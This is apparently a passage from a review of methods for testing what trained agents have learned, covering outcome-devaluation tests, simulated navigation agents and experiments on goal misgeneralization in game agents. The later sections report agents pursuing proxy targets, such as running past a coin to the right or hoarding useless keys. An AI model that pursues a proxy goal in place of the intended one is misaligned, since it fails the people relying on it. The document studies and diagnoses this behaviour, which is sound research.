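The learner with a successor representation passes the devaluation test because it stores rewards separately from its predictions of which places it will visit. When it finds the door closed, it corrects its prediction for B, but its prediction for A still includes a visit to C. To correct that, it would have to leave A again or replay the step from A to B in memory. To distinguish this learner from a planner, an experimenter has to make a change that requires updating the stored predictions, such as closing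 the door.

According to Carvalho and colleagues, Momennejad and colleagues ran this comparison on people in 2017. Participants learned two sequences of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the connections between states swapped, and had to choose between the two starting points. They adjusted to both changes but did better when the rewards had changed.

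To check whether people just learn about rewards faster than about connections, the researchers also changed the reward at states that participants had learned to avoid. A planner should handle this like any other change of reward, but a successor representation contains few or no predicted visits to those states. Participants did about as badly as when the connections had changed, which suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions.

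A learner can be sensitive to devaluation even if much of its behaviour is automatic. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, describe learners that plan which of several practised sequences to start and then run through it automatically. Such a learner could stop setting out for spoiled food even though it no longer chooses each step.

### What an artificial agent would need

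Devaluation can change an action only if whatever chooses the action can get information about the outcome's new value. A rat gets it by remembering that the food made it ill or by feeling full, but many artificial agents have no comparable way to get it.

Suppose researchers train an agent to collect gems in a grid, freeze its policy, and then change the program so that gems earn nothing. The policy receives only a picture of the grid, while the reward goes to the training program. The picture hasn't changed, so the policy gives each move the same probability as before, and the agent keeps collecting gems. It would fail this test however long it had trained, because its architecture gives the policy no information about the change in reward. An experimenter might mistake this failure for a habit.

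*Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (2021) shows how much can depend on such an input. Its agent explored an arena with two possible reward areas. With no information about which one was right, it learned to visit one and then, if that didn't complete the task, the other. When the researchers gave the trained agent the observation it should expect at the right area, it planned a route straight there. It could do this because its designers had built a planning method that used this information, so an agent's success, like its failure, can reflect its architecture.

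For an agent without such an input, researchers could continue training during the devaluation phase by repeatedly placing the agent beside a gem and letting it collect the gem for no reward. But the same network weights affect its behaviour everywhere, so this training might make it worse at moving around or less inclined to collect anything. Following Adams and Dickinson's control group, researchers could devalue a different object for copies of the same agent. If only the agents with worthless gems stop travelling to gems, a general loss of skill can't be the reason.

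### A proposed test for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can read about a change in value, so the missing input need not be a problem. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) outline a devaluation experiment for such agents. They compare two possible explanations of compulsive behaviour in people that de Wit and colleagues also considered: poor knowledge of outcomes and overly strong habits.

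The researchers would reward an agent for particular responses to particular cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that it was now worthless. The test would give no feedback. If the agent kept responding for the worthless outcome, three results would help to explain why:

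| | Poor knowledge of outcomes | Overly strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Which copies keep responding | Both, to a similar extent | Only the copy with long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the internal pathway from cue to response | Agent keeps responding | Agent stops responding |

Language models, unlike rats, are trained on text that describes habits and how they form. An agent might stop responding after brief training and persist after long training because that text describes this pattern. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask models from other developers to predict the results in advance. They would also give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training and see whether it behaved the same way. If the predictions or the copy's behaviour matched what the trained agent did, the match would mean that the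 trained agent's behaviour did not show it had formed a habit.

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on silencing the pathway, because the agent's input would stay the same and nothing it read could explain a change in its responses. But researchers would first have to find separate habitual and goal-directed parts inside the network, and they acknowledge that current architectures rarely separate so cleanly. They have not run the experiment. The closest evidence they cite comes from a text-based choice task in which GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, showed signs of planning from knowledge of where its actions led.

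The two ways of devaluing the outcome would test different things. Telling the agent that the outcome is worthless tests whether it acts on what it reads, much as the students in de Wit's experiment had to act on what they were told about the electrodes. Setting the reward to zero without comment is closer to the experiments on rats, but it works only if the agent retains the experience of getting no reward, through further training or a record it can still read during the test.

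An agent could pass the proposed test while still relying on stored predictions, because the test changes only the outcome's value. Researchers could check for this by having each response earn a token that the agent exchanges for the outcome. The agent would later learn, without making the original response, that the token can no longer be exchanged for anything. An agent that plans should stop earning tokens at once, while one with a successor representation should continue until it has experienced the whole sequence again.

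## Artificial agents trained on the rats' navigation tasks

Researchers have trained artificial agents on simulated versions of the water maze and the plus-maze, mostly to help explain how animals navigate. A simulated agent receives only the inputs its designers give it, so it can't be following a scent trail or a noise from the corridor, but its cues can still be confounded. Most of these studies measure how well an agent learns or how well it copes when a cue disappears, and only a few put cues in conflict.

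*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives a simple example of such a disagreement. Its agents move along a track and have to stop at the rewarded spot, as mice do in a similar experiment. When nothing marks the spot, an agent could track how far it has gone or stop after the usual number of time steps. The researchers tested the agents at unfamiliar speeds to tell which strategy they used. An agent that counted steps should stop past the spot when it moves faster than usual and short of it when it moves slower. The agents still stopped in the right place, so they were tracking distance.

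### Images and a pointer

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, studied agents with two sources of information, either of which is enough to find a hidden target. The task resembles a water maze on dry land. The target is always in the same spot, and the agent starts each trial somewhere else in a walled arena. At every step it receives a small colour image, in which the differently coloured walls serve as landmarks. It also receives a "goal vector" of three numbers: the distance to the target, the target's compass direction, and the direction the agent is facing. The vector stands for what an animal might know from tracking its own movements, although here the simulation computes it.

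The agent loses a point for each step and gains one for reaching the target, so it does best by taking the shortest path. The researchers trained some agents with both inputs, the images and the vector, on every trial. For others, they switched off one of the inputs for 10 trials in every 30. After 4,000 training trials, they tested the agents with both inputs, with images alone and with the vector alone, and averaged the results over ten runs with different seeds.

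Both kinds of agent found the target reliably when they had both inputs. The agents trained with missing inputs also found it nearly every time with either input alone. The agents that always had both inputs during training succeeded on about 56% of trials with images alone and 39% with the vector alone. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance, but both are well below the same agents' success rate with both inputs.

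The low score with the vector is surprising, because the vector's three numbers give the target's position directly, while the images need much more processing. But nothing in training encouraged the agents to ignore the images. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suspect that the agents learned to use whatever combination of the two inputs best reduced the network's errors.

An average of 39% could come from ten agents that each used the vector badly, or from four that mastered it and six that ignored it. Scores for each seed would show which was the case. If it was the second, a claim about what the training method produces would have to describe both kinds of agent.

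Noise during training also changed how much the agents relied on each input. When the researchers made the vector point to slightly wrong places, or took the images from slightly wrong positions, agents that always had both inputs relied less on the inaccurate one. With enough of this noise, they did no better with that input alone than an untrained network. But moderate random variation in the pixels made agents rely more on the images. Success with images alone rose from 56% to 77%, while success with the vector alone fell from 39% to 20%, although the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Pixel noise can push a network to learn more general features, which may explain the result. An experimenter therefore can't safely predict which cue an agent will rely on from how clear each cue was in training.

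### Why removing a cue is not enough

Removing an input tests whether an agent can find the target using the remaining inputs, while a conflict test shows which input it follows. The table lists the expected results for four hypothetical agents.

| What the agent has learned | Images alone | Vector alone | Images and vector in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use only the images | Succeeds | Fails | Follows the images |
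| To use either, but prefer the images | Succeeds | Succeeds | Follows the images |
| To use either, but prefer the vector | Succeeds | Succeeds | Follows the vector |
| To use only the two together | Fails | Fails | Hard to predict |

If an agent can navigate with either the images or the vector alone, removing one of them can't show which it prefers. A conflict test can show which cue the agent follows but, as with rats and image classifiers, not whether it could also have used the other. An experimenter may therefore need both tests.

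Removing an input can also mislead, because an agent that always had both inputs was never trained with the image switched off. It may fail because the missing image disrupts its processing, even if it has learned enough about the vector to find the target. In a conflict test, each input resembles what the agent saw in training, and only the combination is new.

An experiment with people shows why the two questions have different answers. In *How You Get There From Here*, people returned to a starting point using landmarks and their sense of their own movement. Their responses varied less when they had both cues, even when the experimenters shifted the landmarks by up to 90°. But the landmarks alone dominated the direction they took at those shifts, and their sense of movement took over only at larger ones. Removing that sense would presumably have made people less consistent at the smaller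 shifts, and an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that it had been helping to set their direction.

### Turning the pointer away from the target

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also ran a conflict test, but only on agents trained with missing inputs. They left the images unchanged and rotated the vector so that it pointed away from the target. The agents' success fell quickly as the angle grew when they had only the rotated vector. It fell less when they also had the images, and stayed above chance, even though the agents had never encountered conflicting cues in training.

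Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that the agents coped because they had learned to use each input separately. That is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with agents that always had both inputs, which is missing. Those agents might have failed completely when the inputs disagreed, or might have followed the images just as well.

The success rate is also less informative than the place where a rat searches. When an experimenter rotates the landmarks around a pool, they indicate a second spot, and a rat that follows them searches there. The rotated vector indicates no such spot, because the simulation recalculates it from the agent's true position at every step. Suppose the rotation is 60° and an agent follows the vector exactly. The agents move on a grid in which every point has six neighbours, so once this agent is one step from the target, it keeps moving to other points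 one step away and circles the target without ever reaching it. A confused agent would fail too, so the success rate doesn't show how often agents followed the vector.

The researchers could fix this by choosing a false target, calculating the vector to it, and recording whether the agent reaches the false target or the true one first. Each trial would then have two definite possible outcomes, as in the opposite-start probe in a plus-maze, and an agent that reached neither target would count as confused.

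The researchers also mapped where in the arena each unit in the networks' last layer before the output was active. They called a unit "place-like" if it responded to one region whichever way the agent faced. The name comes from place cells, nerve cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. When the networks received only the vector, these regions turned around the target by almost exactly the same angle as the vector. This is expected, because without images, nothing in the network's input distinguishes its true position from the one where it would have received the same vector before the rotation, and those two positions are equally far from the target.

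With both inputs, many of the regions turned much less than the vector, and some didn't turn at all. The number of place-like units also fell as the angle grew. The images therefore kept some of the units' regions from turning fully with the vector. This is consistent with the agents' greater success, but it doesn't show that those units produced it.

The same model may explain an odd result in rats. Rats with damage to the organs of balance, which help an animal track its own movement, learned to find a hidden platform as fast as undamaged rats when the experimenters kept the holding box in one position. When the box moved between trials, the damaged rats learned faster. In the simulation, agents with no vector also learned faster than agents with a slightly noisy one when the starting point varied. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng think that the agents with the noisy vector had learned to combine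 it with the images for one starting point, and that this hindered them when they had to start from others. Their model also predicts that species will handle conflicts differently depending on how often their senses are unreliable in ordinary life.

### When strategy means the actions available

An earlier study, *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2022), gave agents two kinds of action. With world-centred actions, an agent could move in, or turn to face, any of six compass directions. With self-centred actions, it could step forward or turn 60° to its left or right. The agents saw only images. In one task, the target was hidden and fixed. In the other, a red cylinder marked the target, and they moved together to a new place every ten trials.

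Over 15 runs, the agents came to choose mostly world-centred actions when the target was hidden and mostly self-centred ones when the cylinder marked it. There were 12 world-centred actions and three self-centred ones, so the researchers included four copies of each self-centred action to keep the imbalance from biasing the choice.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng use the word "strategy" differently from the rat studies of place and response learning. They define an agent's strategy as the kind of action it uses, whereas the rat studies infer strategy from a probe trial. A rat has only self-centred movements, and it counts as a place learner because of where it ends up. Agents limited to self-centred actions still learned to reach the hidden target from many starting points. Judged by where they went, they would count as place learners too, at least from the starting points they had practised.

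Agents restricted to either kind of action could learn either task, so the task influenced which actions agents chose but didn't make the other kind useless. Agents learned to find the hidden target at similar speeds with either kind. But when the researchers trained agents from 80% of the possible starting points and tested them from the other 20%, agents with self-centred actions found the target less often than those with world-centred ones, and their performance fell further as the arena grew from 2.75 to 5.5 metres across.

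Vijayabaskaran and Cheng think that the agents with self-centred actions had memorized sequences of movements for particular views. They recommend that probe trials in animals also test unfamiliar starting points, because strategy is hard to infer from performance during training. Their own test was not a conflict test, because only one place was correct and an agent could fail by going anywhere else.

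### Pools, shortcuts and a plus-maze

Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a hidden platform in one corner of a square arena. Each group of ten agents had different landmarks, ranging from four coloured walls to one small poster. They sorted the agents' paths by shape with an image classifier that was about 80% accurate. With the poster on the north wall, many agents at first circled at a steady distance from the walls. Later they more often went straight to the platform, or tried one corner and then corrected themselves. Rats and people also tend to search in simple ways before they take direct routes.

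The shape of a path can be misleading, however. In one arena, the colours of the walls made two opposite corners look the same, so the best an agent could do was try one and then, if necessary, the other. Half of its attempts succeeded at the first corner, and the classifier counted those as direct navigation even though the agent had guessed.

Liu and Borisyuk didn't move the poster after training. Agents that reliably went straight to the platform were still almost certainly using the poster, because the other walls looked identical and nothing else distinguished one corner from another. This kind of argument by elimination failed for the real water maze, but it works here because the researchers specified every input. It doesn't show what the agents had learned from the poster. They might have been going to a particular corner, or to a spot at a fixed distance and direction from the poster.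 Sliding the poster along its wall would help distinguish these possibilities, because the two strategies would then lead to different places.

In a second study, *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall sometimes blocked a shortcut into the corridor. Agents for which the shortcut was open in 10% of training episodes took it about half the time by the end of training, while those for which it was open in at least 30% took it nearly every time.

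Opening the shortcut also removed the pink wall, the only coloured landmark. An agent might therefore have headed for the shortcut because it detected a gap, or because it saw no pink. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by closing the shortcut with a white wall, or by putting a pink panel beside the open gap.

The study included a useful control for interpreting network activity. Activity in the trained networks differed depending on whether an agent was about to take the shortcut or the longer route, but this could have been only because agents on the two routes saw different things. The researchers recorded one agent's actions and replayed them through all the networks, so every network received the same views. The difference still grew with training, so it didn't come just from changes in what the agents saw as their behaviour improved.

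In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) compared agents with eight rats in a plus-maze. In some blocks of trials the reward stayed in the same arm, and in others it was always to the right of the starting point. Both rats and agents started some trials from the north and others from the south. The agents could see only the squares next to them, but they could identify which end they were at from symbols near the start.

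Agents whose networks had a form of memory learned both rules. Agents without memory learned to always turn right, which was correct for three of the four combinations of rule and starting point. Such an agent would have scored 75% overall, and an experimenter who looked only at that score might have mistaken it for imperfect knowledge of both rules.

When the experimenters removed the cues, both the rats and the agents with memory got worse at the place rule but not at the turn rule. However, the agents had an easier task because their program switched between two separate sets of outputs depending on which rule applied, while the rats had to work out the rule by trial and error.

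The comparison also lacked a probe in which the place rule and the turn rule called for different choices. Because the agents trained from both ends, they could follow the place rule by turning left after seeing one symbol and right after seeing another, a weakness shared with Tolman's 1946 place task. Pedamonti and colleagues could have ruled out this strategy by training agents from one end only and then testing them from the other.

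### A model that shifts from place to turn

Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, ran the opposite-start probe on a simulated rat that combined two learners. One uses a successor representation, which encodes which places tend to follow which. The other is model-free and learns the value of moving left, right, forward or back when a landmark appears in a given position. The first tends to go to the old food site, and the second tends to repeat the trained turn.

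A third component decides how much weight each learner gets, based on how reliable its recent predictions have been. It keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of each learner's errors and updates it after every new error, *δ*:

Ω ← Ω + *η*(|*δ*| − Ω)

The number *η* sets how quickly old errors stop counting. The largest possible error is 1, so a learner's reliability is 1 − Ω. The place learner's errors are in predicting which places come next, and the model-free learner's are in predicting the amount of reward.

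In probe trials early in training, the simulated rat went to the rewarded place, but later in training it repeated the turn. The place learner started with an advantage because Geerts and colleagues assumed that the rat had already explored the maze. As rewards became predictable, the model-free learner's errors shrank, and it then took control because the researchers had built in a bias towards the learner that needs less computation. The model also reproduced Packard and McGaugh's lidocaine results and the switch from place to turn that Kosaki and colleagues saw after rats ate their fill of the reward.

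These assumptions are enough to produce the shift in the model, but the shift depends heavily on them. An earlier model, described in *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking*, also had separate built-in strategies, but it learned from rewards which one to use in each situation.

The assumptions lead to predictions that experimenters could check. If earlier exploration gives place its advantage, rats that have never explored the maze should have a weaker early preference for place. If food arrives unpredictably, the model-free learner should stay unreliable, and rats should keep going to the place for longer. The model doesn't explain why most of the rats that Cahill and colleagues trained for 84 trials still went to the place, or why rats in water often start with the turn and move to place later. Different settings might reproduce those results,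 but the researchers would need an independent reason for choosing those settings.

Geerts and colleagues also simulated a water-maze experiment with a different conflict. A landmark stood at a fixed distance and direction from a hidden platform, and the experimenters moved both at the start of each session. On the first trial after the move, the landmark indicated the new site, while the rest of the room indicated the old one. Intact rats lingered at the old site, and rats with a damaged hippocampus found the new one faster. The simulated rat also lingered at the old site when it had its place learner and found the new one faster without it.

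### Disabling units and silencing brain regions

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng disabled parts of a network in both of their studies, much as Packard and McGaugh silenced parts of the brain with lidocaine. In 2022 they added noise to single units, and then to all the units of one type. In 2026 they compared the effects of disrupting equal numbers of units of different types. When the target was hidden and agents used world-centred actions, disrupting place-like units did the most harm.

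In some ways, this is a cleaner intervention than an injection. A researcher can choose the exact units, restore them afterwards and repeat the test on an identical copy of the agent. A network with frozen weights also can't learn to compensate for the damage, whereas an animal may. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes rats that learned a water maze with damage to the inner or outer part of the striatum. When tested from a new starting point, they split between place and turn strategies in the same proportions as undamaged rats. The damaged areas may not have been needed for either strategy, or the rats may have learned using the undamaged tissue.

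In the lidocaine experiment, researchers silenced each region just before a conflict probe, so the injection could change which arm a rat chose. The network studies measured only how well the agents found the target. A drop in performance shows that the disabled units were useful, but it doesn't show which strategy they supported or whether the agent had another one available.

Place-like units are not a reliable sign of a place strategy either. In the 2022 study, agents with self-centred actions learned to reach the hidden target without developing place-like units. When a cylinder marked the target, disrupting a single unit of any type severely damaged performance, so the damage was weak evidence of what that type of unit did.

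In the model by Geerts and colleagues, silencing one learner changes the simulated rat's choice, but the designers had made the two learners separate, so control could only pass to the other. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will separate its strategies this clearly. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's network, for example, processes the images and the vector separately at first but then combines them.

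A stronger test would disable the place-like units while the images indicate one target and the vector indicates another. Suppose an agent usually goes to the target in the images. If it goes directly to the other target once those units are disabled, it must already have been able to follow the vector. If it wanders without reaching either target, the units were probably needed for navigation in general. The researchers would also have to disable the same number of other units, to check that the switch depends on the place-like units in particular.

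## Game agents that pursue the wrong target

Most of the navigation studies measured how well an agent finds its target. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested which target a trained agent pursues when the cues disagree. Their experiments, on simple video games, were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning agents.

### A coin that was always on the right

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing one route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin against a wall at the right-hand end. An agent trying to get the coin, reach the wall or move right would therefore have behaved the same way.

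For the probe, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

The researchers measured how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so they also estimated how often it would hit an invisible coin. Even when the coin had always been at the end in training, the agent missed the moved coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, according to this estimate. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have made some difference, but not enough to make the agent go for it reliably.

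A repeat of the experiment shows why a baseline is necessary. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which the program lacked, could explain the gap. Testing the same trained agent with an invisible coin is a better control, because its skill is then the same in both conditions. Armstrong and colleagues also saw their agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall in one level, with the coin in view behind it.

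As a comparison, Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents died or got stuck in levels like those in training, where the coin was usually at the end. This showed whether agents could still play the game, but not how often they died in the levels with moved coins.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and moving it more often reduced them further. Even a few such conflicts helped because an agent that only ran right often earned nothing in those levels.

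A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. The agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the probe placed the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Moving only a few coins may have had such a large effect in CoinRun because a coin in the middle of a level can conflict sharply with a rule of running right, whereas cheese near the corner conflicts only slightly with a rule of going to the corner.

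### Moving right or reaching the wall

An agent that runs past the coin may be moving right or heading for the end wall. Tolman's group did not list a constant direction among their explanations, but Langosco and colleagues did, and they tested it against the wall explanation. They made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should then stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and every time it passed through and kept going.

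This rules out the wall as the target, but the agent may have learned either to go right or to keep moving away from where it started. Mirrored levels, with the start on the right and the coin on the left, would distinguish these two possibilities, provided the agent could still play with the picture reversed.

Avoiding obstacles might explain some of the missed coins, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since an agent that only avoided obstacles could remain at the start. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which their agent stayed on the left, apparently because monsters blocked the way. An experimenter could test this explanation by counting only levels in which the coin lies on open ground.

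The wall experiment also revealed a conflict between the network's two outputs. Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two share most of their processing. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training but don't directly determine its moves.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it and fell as the agent went through. The actor was moving right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and neither was following the coin.

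A researcher who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent sought the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly in all 114 runs. The critic's estimate reflects something the agent learned, but it can't replace a behavioural test.

### Losing a skill or pursuing another target

An agent can also fail a test because the change has disrupted its skills. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a version of CoinRun in which they altered the picture's contrast and the agent could no longer play properly. Such a failure provides little evidence about what the agent was pursuing.

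Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and repeatedly lost points. It could observe these losses, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

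Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the two failures apart from the path an agent takes. They calculate how probable the path, *τ*, would be if the agent were trying to maximize some reward, *R*, averaged over the possible rewards:

*p*ₐ(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

Here *η*(*R*) is the prior probability of each reward. They then calculate the path's probability if the agent were following a fixed rule with no target, again averaging over the possible rules. If the agent earns little reward but the path is more probable under the first description, they count it as goal misgeneralization.

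The researchers tried this in a small grid where each possible reward was for reaching a particular square. The calculation assigned a probability of more than 99.9% of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the target's old location, and about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The researchers had generated these paths with a program, so the test shows that the calculation works on clear cases. They acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical for larger games.

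Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which they provisionally define as being able to learn to do so with a little further training. CoinRun agents had little reason to practise going back to the left, so an agent that leaves a coin behind might be bad at turning round rather than pursuing something else. Researchers could briefly train a copy of the agent on moved coins and compare it with a new agent given the same training. If the copy learned much faster, it already had most of the skill.

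### More keys than it could use

In the game of keys and chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Pictures of keys in the corner of the screen showed how many it was carrying. Sometimes the agent tried to reach these pictures and spent the rest of the attempt there instead of opening the remaining chests.

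This resembles devaluation, since something useful in training becomes worthless in the test. The gem collector in the earlier example received no input showing that the reward had changed, but this agent could see how many keys and chests there were, so it could in principle have worked out that it had enough keys. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. It may instead have learned a fixed order, keys first and then chests, without valuing keys for themselves. The attempts to reach the pictures favour the first description because they continued when only chests were left, though they happened only occasionally.

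One of Shah and colleagues' experiments has a similar design with clearer comparisons. An agent in a grid earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. Some agents trained in 25-step attempts, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step attempts. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer attempts picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random. Their results show that a trained agent could do better in the same situation, and the random agent provides a baseline for how many shields to expect by accident.

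### Colour, shape and a third explanation

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, so it could follow either the colour or the shape it had been trained on. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, a count that excludes runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

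An animal experimenter would first check that the subject could see both objects. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the agent often couldn't. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it could see, and choose at random if it could see both or neither. If the two objects vanished independently, that agent would reach the gem in about 65% of runs. Poor visibility therefore probably inflated the 89%, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

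Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so the step count showed whether an agent had kept its skill. To measure accidental contact, they made one object invisible. Agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the line, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

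Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line. If the agents had been following yellow, the line's color shouldn't have mattered.

The explanation is that the agents receive a picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent could find a yellow line by looking at only one channel. The table shows what would happen on a black background if such an agent also paid some attention to shape.

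| Test | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both, and the line looks exactly like the trained target | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both, and the line looks exactly like the trained target |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

An agent that uses the green channel would seem to follow colour in the first test and shape in the second, even though it used the same cue in both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and one preference accounted for about 56% of the variation in the other. The original maze had coloured background textures, which may have made the green channel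 more useful and so produced the apparent preference for yellow.

But the channel explanation is incomplete. The researchers also trained agents to find a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents should all have gone to the line, because it looks the same as the trained target in the red channel. Instead, they split about evenly between the line and the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

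### How many agents is enough?

Langosco and colleagues wrote in the published paper that each behaviour was consistent across ten seeds, but they didn't give results for each seed, so a reader can't tell how much the agents varied. The 114 runs at the permeable wall and the 102 choices between gem and line are counts of runs, not of separately trained agents.

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment with the green line, the same training procedure produced some agents that strongly preferred the line and others that strongly preferred the gem, and most of them were equally skilled. A researcher who trained only one agent could have reported either preference. Rats in the same experiment also differ, as the sign-trackers and goal-trackers did, but these agents' training runs differed only in the starting weights and the particular mazes used.

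To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line and gave each one 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. It was tested in 1,000 mazes, so its preference was not a fluke of testing. How often such agents occur is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. If the rate is one in 512, a researcher who trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one.

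The simpler maze cut training from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, which made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents. Researchers can't train the largest AI models hundreds of times, so they could miss a rare outcome of this kind.

### Targets left over from earlier training

Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, but they varied the sequences. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 96 trained on one target and then on another, such as a red cross followed by a red ring. They found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues reported. The channel results make this less surprising because they show that an apparent preference for colour can depend on details of the pictures.

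The agents' choices were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

The agent still valued features of the first target after training on the second, even when the second target didn't share them. If the targets did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. This reduced learning resembles blocking in rats.

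Brown and Young's mathematical model, which they based partly on theories of animal learning, accounts for both effects. It adds up the values of an object's features, and training raises the total for the target towards a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose that this level is 1, every feature starts at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn:

1. The agent trains on a red cross. Red and cross each rise to 0.5.
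2. It then trains on a red ring, which already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The missing 0.5 is shared equally, so red rises to 0.75 and ring to only 0.25.
3. In a test with a black cross and a black ring, the cross is worth 0.5 and the ring 0.25. The agent leans towards the cross, although its latest training was on rings.

If the first target had been a black cross, the red ring would have started at 0, and ring would have risen to 0.5.

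The full model has 57 adjustable parameters and covers all 298 agents, including those trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one target, it also predicted the choices of agents with two targets. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young argue that having many similar sequences partly makes up for using only one seed per sequence. That is reasonable for overall patterns, such as the greater influence of shape, but one agent is weak evidence about what any particular sequence produces.

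### Choosing levels that expose the wrong target

If training on a few levels with moved coins can correct an agent, developers could try to find such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible at a proxy goal there and still do badly at the intended one. They show why rare distinguishing levels may not help. Suppose the reward in each level runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so if training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop with this agent.

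Their alternative is to train on levels where the agent has the most room to improve. The regret of a policy *π* in a level *θ* is the best reward that any policy could expect there, minus what *π* can expect:

*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max *V*(*π*′; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*)

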